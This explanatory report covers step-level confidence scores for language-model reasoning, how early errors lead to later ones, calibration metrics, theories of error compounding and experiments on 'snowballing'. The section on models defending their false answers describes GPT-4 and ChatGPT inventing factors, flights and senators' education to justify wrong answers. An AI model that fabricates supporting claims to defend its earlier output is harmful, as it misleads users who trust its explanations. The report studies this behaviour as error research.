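# Step-level confidence in language models' reasoning, and how early errors lead to later ones

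## Steps, errors and confidence: the basic ideas

Step-level confidence is an estimate of how likely each step in a language model's written reasoning is to be correct. Most methods for estimating confidence score only the final answer. Such a score can warn a user that a solution may be wrong, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* that it does not show which step went wrong. Each step builds on those before it, so one early error can lead to many later ones. Researchers are therefore interested in scores that drop as soon as a mistake occurs, while a person or a program can still step in.

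### How a model writes its reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33 and "your" with 0.15. The system draws one token from this distribution, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The system repeats this process, so every new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. In ordinary generation, the model can't delete a token it has written. It can write "wait, that is wrong" later, but the mistaken token stays in the text that later predictions depend on.

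A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal computation of one of its models and found that it picks the rhyming word of a line of verse before writing the line (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). They also found that when asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, although it had actually run a rough estimate and a separate last-digit calculation in parallel. Written reasoning can therefore be a poor record of the computation behind it. It still affects what follows, because later tokens depend on the text whether or not it describes that computation accurately.

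A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long one. A step is a segment of that chain, with no standard length. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, found that definitions vary with the model, the problem and the aim of the research, and chose to start a new step wherever the model leaves a blank line. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the vast majority of earlier work uses this rule, and that it fails when a model uses single line breaks or few of them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 maths solutions in which experts marked the first error. Some solutions were split into short fragments and others into long paragraphs that held several inferences, so they had another model place the line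 breaks more evenly. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, count each sentence as a step. The definition affects measured error rates: if a right sentence and a wrong one are merged into a single step, and that step is marked wrong, the share of wrong steps rises from a half to one.

### Errors that later steps inherit, and errors they add

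Take a small problem. A shop has 12 boxes of 15 pencils, gives away 30 pencils and shares the rest equally among 5 classes. How many does each class get? The shop starts with 180 pencils, keeps 150, and each class gets 30. Suppose a model writes this instead:

1. 12 × 15 = 170
2. 170 − 30 = 140
3. 140 / 5 = 28

Step 1 is the first error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) defines the first error as the earliest step that asserts something false, whether it misstates the problem, gets the physics or mathematics wrong, or misreports an earlier result in the solution. Trying an approach and dropping it does not count as an error, but a false statement made along the way does. The first error is much harder to agree on in real solutions than in this example. In the paper's pilot study, six annotators read 18 physics solutions, and pairs of annotators agreed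 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Any study that scores a detector on finding the exact step relies on labels with this kind of noise.

The subtraction and division in steps 2 and 3 are correct, but their results are wrong for the shop because they inherit the error. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls a step like this, which is valid in isolation but has a faulty premise, an accumulation error. It calls an error native if the fault lies in the step itself. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of steps that inherit an error debatable, and label nothing after the first error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, accepts a later step that only restates the position, but marks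 it incorrect if it uses the earlier mistake to move the argument forward. By that rule the pencil solution has three wrong steps, although a check of the arithmetic alone would find only one.

Now suppose the model adds, "170 is right, since 10 × 15 = 150 and 2 × 15 = 20." This is a different kind of failure, because nothing in the earlier lines implies that 2 × 15 is 20, and the claim is false whatever the details of the problem. A model that can do the rest of this problem would almost certainly answer 30 if asked only for 2 × 15. It gives the false product here because that makes the total 170. Errors of this kind are induced errors. The process by which one mistake makes others more likely is called snowballing, after *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), the first study of it.

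Asking the model about the same point on its own is also a practical test for induced errors. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran two small models, with 4 billion parameters each, on 2,500 problems. When an answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step and, if the error was factual, rewrote the fact as a standalone question for the small model. In nearly 70% of the samples with a hallucination, the small model then answered correctly. That figure probably overstates the share of errors induced by earlier ones. The faulty step may itself be the first error, context can be misleading without containing a mistake, and a model that gets a fact right half the time will sometimes answer the standalone question correctly by luck.

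In this report, "hallucination" means a false or unsupported claim stated as fact. The field has no agreed definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They argue for that strict definition because an answer that admits doubt gives the reader a cue to check it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) similarly describe hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements, and attribute them to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

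A reasoning error is a fault in the working, such as a miscalculation or an inference that does not follow. Some reasoning errors are also hallucinations, such as "12 × 15 = 170" stated without hedging. "12 × 15 is perhaps 170" is still a miscalculation, but Kim and colleagues would not call it a hallucination because it is hedged. An invented date in a biography is a hallucination that involves no reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "reasoning hallucination" for the overlap, meaning output that looks logically valid but contains logical errors.

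### Confidence in a step, in a prefix and in an answer

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had models print two percentages after every step, one for the step itself and one for the chance that all steps so far were correct. The second is confidence in the prefix, meaning everything up to and including the current step. Confidence in the final answer is a further quantity again. For the pencil solution, ideal scores would run like this:

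| Latest step | Step, given the earlier text | Whole prefix | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 170 | low | low | low, unless the model corrects itself |
| 170 − 30 = 140 | high | low | low, unless the model corrects itself |
| 140 / 5 = 28 | high | low | zero for the answer 28 |
| "2 × 15 = 20" | low | low | zero for the answer 28 |

In the second row, a detector that judges each step against the text before it should pass 170 − 30 = 140, because the subtraction is right. The model should also put nearly all its probability on 140 after "170 − 30 =". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that uncertainty in earlier steps can affect later ones even when the next-token distribution looks confident. A purely local detector can therefore catch this mistake only at step 1. If it misses, the next two steps score well and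 make the solution look better than it did before.

Lu and colleagues had a language model label more than 200,000 steps for two things: whether the step introduced something false or unsupported, and whether the reasoning so far had gone wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, 38.8% of steps got the first label and 59.0% got the second, so at least a fifth of all its steps were acceptable in themselves but came after the reasoning had gone wrong. For a reasoning model of similar size, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the shares were 13.7% and 27.6%. Their definition of a bad prefix is looser than Theron's because it lets a chain recover if the model corrects itself. Theron's criterion is that all steps so far are correct, which can never become true again after an error.

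A model's confidence in its answer can be measured before it finishes reasoning. The method in *STEP* (2026) cuts the chain after a given step, appends the words "Final Answer:" and reads off the probabilities of the candidate answers. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, has the model finish the solution five times from each cut and measures how much the answers vary. As *CALIBER* (2026) explains, an estimate made before any reasoning can only reflect how often the model succeeds on such a prompt, while one made afterwards can take account of the particular solution. If a model solves 19 in 20 problems of this type, its confidence should be 95% before it starts, but should fall to zero once it has written the wrong value, 28.

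A right answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are sound. If the model had made two errors and written 170 − 30 = 150, it would still have reached the correct answer of 30. In practice, 231 of the 2,017 chains in which Theron found an error still ended with the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected 154 right-answer solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models, and 24 contained a reasoning error. In *ProcessBench*, which used older and weaker models, the share of right-answer solutions with a faulty step rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest Olympiad-level set.

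The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. It can mean the model's certainty, as expressed in its token probabilities, or the reliability of the step. Liu and colleagues separate the two because a logically flawed step can have a high token probability, and a correct but unusual step can have a low one. How closely certainty tracks reliability has to be measured.

### How to tell whether a confidence score is any good

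A score is calibrated if it matches the actual share of correct cases: of 100 steps that each get 90%, about 90 should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error. One sorts the steps into bins by their confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that was correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (steps in bin / all steps) × |share correct − average confidence|

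Suppose 60 steps have a confidence of 0.95 and 51 of them (0.85) are right, while 40 steps have a confidence of 0.70 and 26 of them (0.65) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Zhao computed this error with ten bins at each step position, using the token probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic, and found that it rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Zhao had no labels for single steps and scored every step against the final answer. As Zhao notes, the rise therefore reflects how well early and late scores forecast the final outcome. It doesn't establish that confidence in the steps themselves becomes less reliable with depth.

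A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for detecting errors. If 5% of steps are wrong, a score of 95% for every step is perfectly calibrated but can't separate wrong steps from right ones. AUROC measures how well a score ranks wrong steps above right ones. It is the chance that a random wrong step gets a higher suspicion score than a random right one, with ties counted as half. For example, if two wrong steps have suspicion scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and four right steps have 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the wrong step scores higher in seven of the eight wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A constant score ties in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

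To act on a score, someone picks a threshold and flags the steps that fall on the wrong side of it. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that are flagged. If 8 of 100 steps are wrong, and a detector flags 10 steps of which 6 are wrong, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. It has also flagged 4 of the 92 correct steps, a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Some studies, including Yeadon and colleagues', report sensitivity, which is the same as recall, and specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

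Precision depends heavily on how rare errors are. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and a detector has 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 are wrong, and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 right steps. Only 40 of its 230 flags are correct, a precision of about 17%. The detector classifies 80% of all steps correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly.

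Five per cent is a realistic share of steps to count as errors if the detector is looking only for the first error in each chain. A chain has at most one first error, and the chains that Lu and colleagues collected averaged between 18 and 32 steps depending on the model, so first errors can make up no more than about 3% to 5.5% of their steps. If every false step counts, the share is higher. Lu and colleagues measured rates of 13.7% and 38.8%, at which roughly 39% and 72% of the same detector's flags would be correct. At 5%, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20% to about 4%, with no loss of recall, for half its flags to be correct.

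## Theory: how the reliability of single steps adds up over a chain

If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of 20 steps has only a 36% chance of containing no errors. How fast reliability falls with length depends mainly on whether the error rate changes along the chain and whether the model can recover from mistakes.

### The simple model

Suppose that every step is right with the same probability p, that errors in different steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the chain. Two steps then succeed with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p^t. To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set p^t = s and take logarithms:

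t = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99, the chance of success falls to 80% after about 22 steps and to 50% after about 69. With p = 0.999, it falls to 80% after about 223 steps and to 50% after about 693.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this length the horizon and draws an optimistic conclusion from the formula. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improving from 99% to 99.5% takes the horizon from 69 steps to 138, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Another quarter of a percentage point doubles the horizon again.

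### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same formula to argue that autoregressive models, which produce each token from the ones before it, are doomed. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), e is the probability that any one token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows, and LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making this argument at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

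Under the formula, even a small e makes failure likely over a long output, because e applies to every token. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, a model has an even chance of failing within 693 tokens, or a page or two of text. For an even chance of writing 20,000 tokens correctly, it would need an error rate of about 0.0035% per token.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from an error. LeCun has conceded part of this, saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, 2024) that independence is "a very strong assumption".

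The argument depends on what counts as a correct answer. A single error is decisive if the text must contain no false statements, but if only the final result has to be right, the model can still correct itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argued that a model can reach a wrong answer in its working and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. This refutes the claim that the probability of error can only rise, but leaves open how often models recover in practice.

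### Adding recovery

Miranda's proposed rival is a chain with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model that is on track has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, and one that is off track has a 10% chance of recovering. If S(t) is the probability of being on track after step t, then

S(t+1) = 0.98 × S(t) + 0.10 × (1 − S(t))

Starting from S(0) = 1, the probability is 88% after 10 steps and 83% after 50. Without recovery, it would be 0.98^50, or 36%, after 50 steps. With recovery, it levels off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) = 83%, because at that point as many chains recover as go wrong at each step.

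The result is sensitive to the recovery rate. At 1% per step instead of 10%, only 48% of chains are on track after 50 steps, and the share falls toward a third as chains get longer. If the language model never notices an early mistake, the recovery rate is near zero and the simple model applies again. Recovery also doesn't change the chance of getting through 50 steps without any error, which is still 36%. Miranda suggests testing whether the two-state chain fits better than (1 − e)^n when a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean, lets a model back up and try again, but reports no results.

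### Whether the error rate stays constant

Sinha and colleagues had models repeatedly look up a number in a supplied list and add it to a running total, a task that needs no planning. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when the best model, Qwen3-32B, answered without written reasoning, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 steps. If its accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% on every step, including the first. Instead, accuracy on single steps fell as the run went on, partly because of self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own mistakes.

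Agents on longer tasks seem to show the opposite pattern. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next stretch of work. Ord measured task length by the time a human would need. Later analyses, which *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reviews, fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/c)^κ), where κ = 1 means a constant hazard and κ below 1 a falling one. For leading models κ was between 0.6 and 0.9, and Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. The difference matters to anyone who needs high reliability. At κ = 0.6, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is only 15% of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, compared with about a third at κ = 1.

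*Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose half of all problems have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 5%. The average rate at the first step is 2.55%. After 50 steps, 95% of the easy chains but only 8% of the hard ones are still free of errors, so the average rate among the remaining chains is 0.47%. The average falls because most of the hard chains have dropped out, not because any chain has become more reliable. Running the same agent on the same task many times can separate the two explanations, which a single success curve over many tasks can't do.

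Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that tokens differ too much for one error rate to describe them. In their model a text of n tokens has k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and the rest are nearly certain from context:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If the number of key tokens, k, grows with the logarithm of the text's length, n, reliability decays as a power of n. If k grows with the square root of n, reliability decays faster, but still slower than exponentially. If k stops growing, the risk of an error stops growing too. With an error rate of 1% on every token, a text of 1,000 tokens would be correct 0.004% of the time. If only 20 key tokens had that error rate and the rest had no errors, the text would be correct 82% of the time.

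The weak point is the assumption that k grows more slowly than n. In the main measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, key tokens make up about 9% of natural text. If this share is constant, k grows in proportion to n, and reliability still decays exponentially, but more slowly, to 40% at 1,000 tokens and 0.01% at 10,000. Decay is slower than exponential only if the share shrinks as texts get longer, which they propose as a hypothesis. They describe the framework as "a synthesis, not a derivation" and have not fitted it to data.

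Some tasks also leave no room for unimportant tokens. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shift every letter of a string by one place, add long numbers, or multiply strings of quantum operators, without tools. An answer counted only if every symbol was right. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to some length and then collapsed, faster than any exponential. The simple model failed on all 19 combinations of model and task, and the collapse came at lengths between 7 and 344. One formula that fits the pattern is

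P(correct) = exp(−β × N × α^(N−1))

where N is the length, β the initial error rate and α the factor by which the rate grows with each added symbol. With β = 0.001 and α = 1.05, accuracy is 98% at length 10, 58% at 50 and 13% at 70. With α = 1 it would still be 93% at 70.

A mixture of easy and hard problems can't explain this cliff, since mixing makes decay look slower than exponential. Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but their curves don't establish this. Errors could be independent within each string but more common in longer strings, for instance because the model loses its place. In the letter task, a wrong letter doesn't pass a wrong value to the next position. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so the model's full reply was about ten times as long as N. Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

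### Exposure bias

The idea that one error leads to others is older than reasoning models. In standard training, known as teacher forcing, a language model predicts each next token of a text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own text. This mismatch is called exposure bias. An error puts the model in a context unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, made the idea precise by borrowing from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn by copying an expert. Let ε be the model's average error per step on the expert's own text, and T the number of steps. The extra error R that the model accumulates when it writes alone then lies between two limits:

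Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

The lower limit applies if mistakes don't affect later steps. The upper limit applies in the worst case, where a single mistake makes every step after it wrong. That mistake can happen at any of T steps and can affect up to T steps. For 500 steps and ε = 0.001, the limits are 0.5 and 250. Quadratic growth in the amount of error is consistent with the exponential formula, which gives the chance of having no error at all.

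To see where real text falls, Arora and colleagues had the small model GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages for up to 512 tokens, and used a version trained further on Wikipedia as the expert. Error grew almost quadratically. When the model always chose the most likely token, it accumulated 61% more error than the lower limit, compared with 39% more under ordinary random sampling. "Error" here is a gap between the two models' probabilities, so the experiment measures drift from the expert's style and content and doesn't count false statements.

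*DiffCoT* (2026) applies the same account to reasoning. In training, a model continues from correct earlier steps, but in use those steps may be wrong. This account fits models trained only on worked solutions better than it fits current reasoning models. Reinforcement learning has a model continue from its own steps, including mistaken ones, and rewards attempts that end well, so the model practices recovering from errors.

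### Combining step scores

A score for the whole prefix doesn't require independent errors. By the chain rule of probability,

P(steps 1 to t all correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1 correct) × …

and so on up to step t. Three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 give a prefix confidence of 0.84. Multiplying is valid only if each score is the chance that the step is right given that everything before it is right.

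If the scores are instead each step's overall chance of being correct, they only set limits on the prefix's reliability. It is at most the lowest step score (0.90 in this example) and at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates (0.83). For 20 steps at 0.95 each, the limits are 0 and 0.95, which are nearly useless. Either way, prefix confidence can't exceed the lowest step score and can't rise as the model adds steps, unless new evidence changes the estimate for an earlier step. Models that state both kinds of confidence tend not to compound them properly.

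Multiplying step confidences also magnifies small biases in them. If steps are right 99% of the time but a detector assigns each step a 97% chance of being right, the product after 50 steps is 22%, while the true figure is 61%. Multiplying raw token probabilities is worse, because connecting words and polite phrases lower the product without making the reasoning less sound.

### Carrying doubt forward with a hidden Markov model

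Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, treat the correctness of each step as a hidden state. The monitor receives only a confidence score, which tends to be higher when the step is correct. A hidden Markov model combines this score with the monitor's estimate from the previous step. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, use the same kind of model and describe the update in two parts.

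Take the earlier rates of 2% for going wrong and 10% for recovering, and suppose the monitor is 95% sure that the chain is on track. Before seeing the next score, it predicts 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936. The score then comes out low. If low scores occur 10% of the time on track and 60% of the time off track, Bayes' rule gives

(0.936 × 0.10) / (0.936 × 0.10 + 0.064 × 0.60) = 0.71

If the next score is high, the same calculation brings confidence back up to 0.86, so one high score only partly reverses the earlier drop.

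Saravanakumar and colleagues use the forward-backward algorithm, which adds a second pass from the end of the chain to the beginning so that later scores can revise the estimates for earlier steps. This helps to locate an error afterwards but does not improve the estimate for the latest step, which is the one that matters for stopping a chain in time. They also use the estimates to decide when the model should re-examine its work. On two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, they report a calibration error 76% lower than that of the best simple rule, and an accuracy gain of 14.7 percentage points with twice as many tokens. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the extra tokens. Their proof that the method beats a plain threshold on the scores holds only if the hidden Markov model describes the chain correctly.

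Inherited errors are a problem for that assumption. If a monitor's design assumes that steps score low after an error, a valid subtraction such as 170 − 30 = 140 in the pencil solution will raise its confidence that the solution is correct. A better model would need to distinguish a new mistake from a valid step that follows one.

Song and colleagues' results suggest that carrying scores forward improves the probabilities more than the ranking. They estimated whether a chain would reach the right answer, not whether each step was correct, in nine combinations of model and problem set. Carrying a single score forward with a filter beat a moving average in all nine on the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. But its AUROC, which measures ranking, was below that of the best simple baseline in eight of the nine. Ranking improved when the filter also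 used other evidence, such as phrases in which the model checks or corrects itself. The largest gain in AUROC was 0.110, on the hardest MATH problems. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, none of the added signals beat the baseline.

### The Recurrent Confidence Chain

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, use a simpler memory. Their method first compares every token of one step with every token of the next and computes attention weights, which measure how strongly the tokens are related. It keeps only links with a weight above 0.5, to filter out words that don't bear on the reasoning. The average probability of the linked tokens in the new step gives a step score, q. The method then mixes this score with the running confidence p:

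p_i = δ × q_i + (1 − δ) × p_(i−1)

The running value starts at the first step's score, and δ sets how much weight the newest step gets. The last value serves as the confidence in the final answer.

On maths questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, the method cut the calibration error of Qwen3-8B to 3.6%, against 10.1% for the next best method. For Gemma3-12B, it cut the error to 5.1%, against 9.5%. On CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, the method had the lowest error for Qwen by a small margin but came second for Gemma, with an error of 11.0% against 10.1% for the best method. Mao and Venkat found that δ has a large effect and usually works best between 0.2 and 0.6. They did not test whether the running score finds wrong steps.

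The update is an average, so it can rate a prefix as more reliable than its weakest step, which is impossible if the prefix is reliable only when every step is correct. The table shows a chain with a doubtful first step and three good ones, using δ = 0.4. The product treats each score as conditional on the earlier steps being correct.

| Step | Step score | Product | Lowest score so far | Recurrent average |
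|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

Mao and Venkat designed the method to keep high confidence in late steps from hiding low confidence in early ones, but the average only delays this problem. By the tenth step, the first step's score makes up 1% of the total.

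## Experiments in which models defend their own false answers

In the study that introduced the term "snowballing", Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. In one set, the models had to say whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and every number was. In another, they had to say whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. In the third, they were given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and had to say whether a traveler could get from one city to another, which was never possible. A model that answers wrongly and then explains its answer has to invent a factor, a senator's education or a flight, all of which are easy to check.

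When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no, because 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new session, without its earlier answer in the context, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across the three sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false when tested this way, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The claims they identified look like induced errors.

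The averages combine very different results. ChatGPT recognized 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors, and ignorance explains the other 63% of false factors just as well. The numbers were also all prime, so the right answer to "Is it divisible by 13?" was always no, and a model that tended to answer no would seem to recognize its mistakes. This objection applies less to the senator questions. GPT-4 wrongly said that John P. Hale, a New Hampshire senator, had attended the University of Pennsylvania, then in a new session confirmed that he had represented New Hampshire but denied that he had attended the university.

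The high error rates, 60% for ChatGPT and 83% for GPT-4, are weak evidence of how well the models can do these tasks, because every question in a set had the same right answer. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite numbers to the test from a later study that had also used only primes. One version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and a version from three months later almost always guessed "composite". With only primes in the test, a change in the preferred guess can look like a collapse in ability.

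The main finding is less sensitive to this problem because it concerns what the models say after a wrong answer. For the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues reran the tests on newer versions of both models, which recognized 91% and 93% of their false claims. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model, recognized 94%.

### Committing to an answer too early

GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98% of the time. Both models are transformers, a type of network that does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Finding a route or testing whether a number is prime takes a series of steps, so a model that answers in its first token may have to guess. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results that support this, but those results apply only to problems above some unknown size, so they don't establish that 12 flights are too many to search in one token.

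Once the guess is in the text, the most natural continuation is an explanation that agrees with it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes snowballing as false text strengthening the model's learned associations with a false output.

Reasoning before answering, instead of guessing first, reduced the errors. With the instruction "Let's think step by step", ChatGPT's wrong answers fell from 902 out of 1,500 to 141, and GPT-4's from 1,251 to 58. But 123 of ChatGPT's remaining wrong answers and 55 of GPT-4's still contained a claim that the model could recognize as false when asked about it separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E, when there were two, and listed a third, to city C, that didn't exist. The invented flight looks like an induced error, because it brings the list up to the three flights ChatGPT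 had just claimed. The next step relied on that flight and so inherited the error.

The instruction worked less well on questions that combined three problems, such as asking which of three numbers were not prime. Both models got more than half of these wrong, and over 65% of the wrong answers involved snowballing. Zhang and colleagues read the replies and found that the models had again committed to answers too early. Changing how the models pick tokens didn't help much either. With beam search, which tracks several candidate texts instead of one, Llama's overall error rate stayed at 67%.

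Reasoning first also gives a model more computation before it answers, so these results can't separate the effect of committing early from the effect of having less computation. Diffusion language models allow a cleaner test because they start with blank tokens and can fill them in any order. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) gave three such models a one-token slot for the answer, and all of them filled it very early. Delaying the answer improved accuracy more than a matching delay to part of the reasoning, which suggests that early commitment is itself harmful. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that putting the answer first makes ordinary left-to-right models much less accurate, but not diffusion models, which can still settle the answer last.

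Even reasoning models may settle on an answer long before they state it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted the reasoning model Qwen3-4B after every sentence and made it answer immediately. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Those tokens didn't necessarily defend a mistake, since a model can answer an easy question correctly from the start and keep that answer.

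Models also commit to an answer later on some tasks. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used puzzles with many valid solutions, cut each chain of reasoning at nine points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. The typical chain didn't become 90% committed to its final solution until 40% to 80% of the way through, depending on the model and the puzzle. Commitment jumped when the model first tried out a value, with a phrase such as "Suppose E4 = V2".

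### Measuring what happens after a fabrication

A yes/no question almost forces a model to support its answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) instead looked for snowballing in ordinary factual writing, such as biographies, by open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families. The models had up to 32 billion parameters and wrote without a separate reasoning stage. Claude split each text into single claims and used web search to mark each one as supported or unsupported, with unsupported claims counted as fabrications.

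Chakrabarti also compared each model with a stronger one, usually the largest of the same family. For any candidate token x, the gap between the two is

δ(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_stronger(x)

It is positive if the model finds the token more likely than the stronger model does. Averaging over the tokens that the model might write, weighted by its own probabilities, gives

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

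The average gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It equals the tokens' average surprisal under the stronger model minus the model's own entropy. The variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much the gap varies from token to token.

Suppose a model gives two birth years a probability of 50% each. If the stronger model gives each of them 25%, the gap is 0.69 for both, so the average is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0. If the stronger model gives them 62.5% and 10%, the gaps are −0.22 and 1.61. The average is still 0.69, but the standard deviation is now 0.92, because one year is a good choice and the other a bad one. The first model's entropy is the same in both cases.

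From this, Chakrabarti argues that no detector that uses only the model's own probabilities can measure the spread. Calculating the spread does require the stronger model, but so does calculating the average gap. The algebra can't rule out that entropy rises and falls with the spread closely enough to be useful.

The measurements suggest that entropy tracks the spread at the start of a fabrication but not just after it. These are the values for Qwen3-8B, compared with Qwen3-14B, around the first unsupported claim:

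| Quantity | Just before | At the first token | Level it settles at | Half-life (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own entropy | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Average gap | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 |

The half-life is the number of tokens the excess takes to fall by half. Across four model sizes, it was 0.2 to 0.9 tokens for entropy and 3.4 to 4.6 tokens for the spread. Entropy is high when the model picks the first token of a false claim, then drops because the rest of the phrase is easy to predict. A detector based on entropy therefore has about one token in which to flag the claim.

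The spread also fades within a few words, and both it and the entropy settle about 10% above their earlier levels. When Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3, a model from another family, as the standard, the typical half-life of the spread fell to 1.5 tokens, compared with 0.4 for entropy. The difference is real but too brief to explain errors several sentences later.

### Does one false claim cause the next?

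In texts that contained both supported and unsupported claims, a claim was more likely to be false if the previous claim was false. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the chance of a false claim rose from 74% after a true claim to 80% after a false one, a factor of 1.08. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 29% to 50%, a factor of 1.71. Chakrabarti concludes that errors compound more strongly in larger models.

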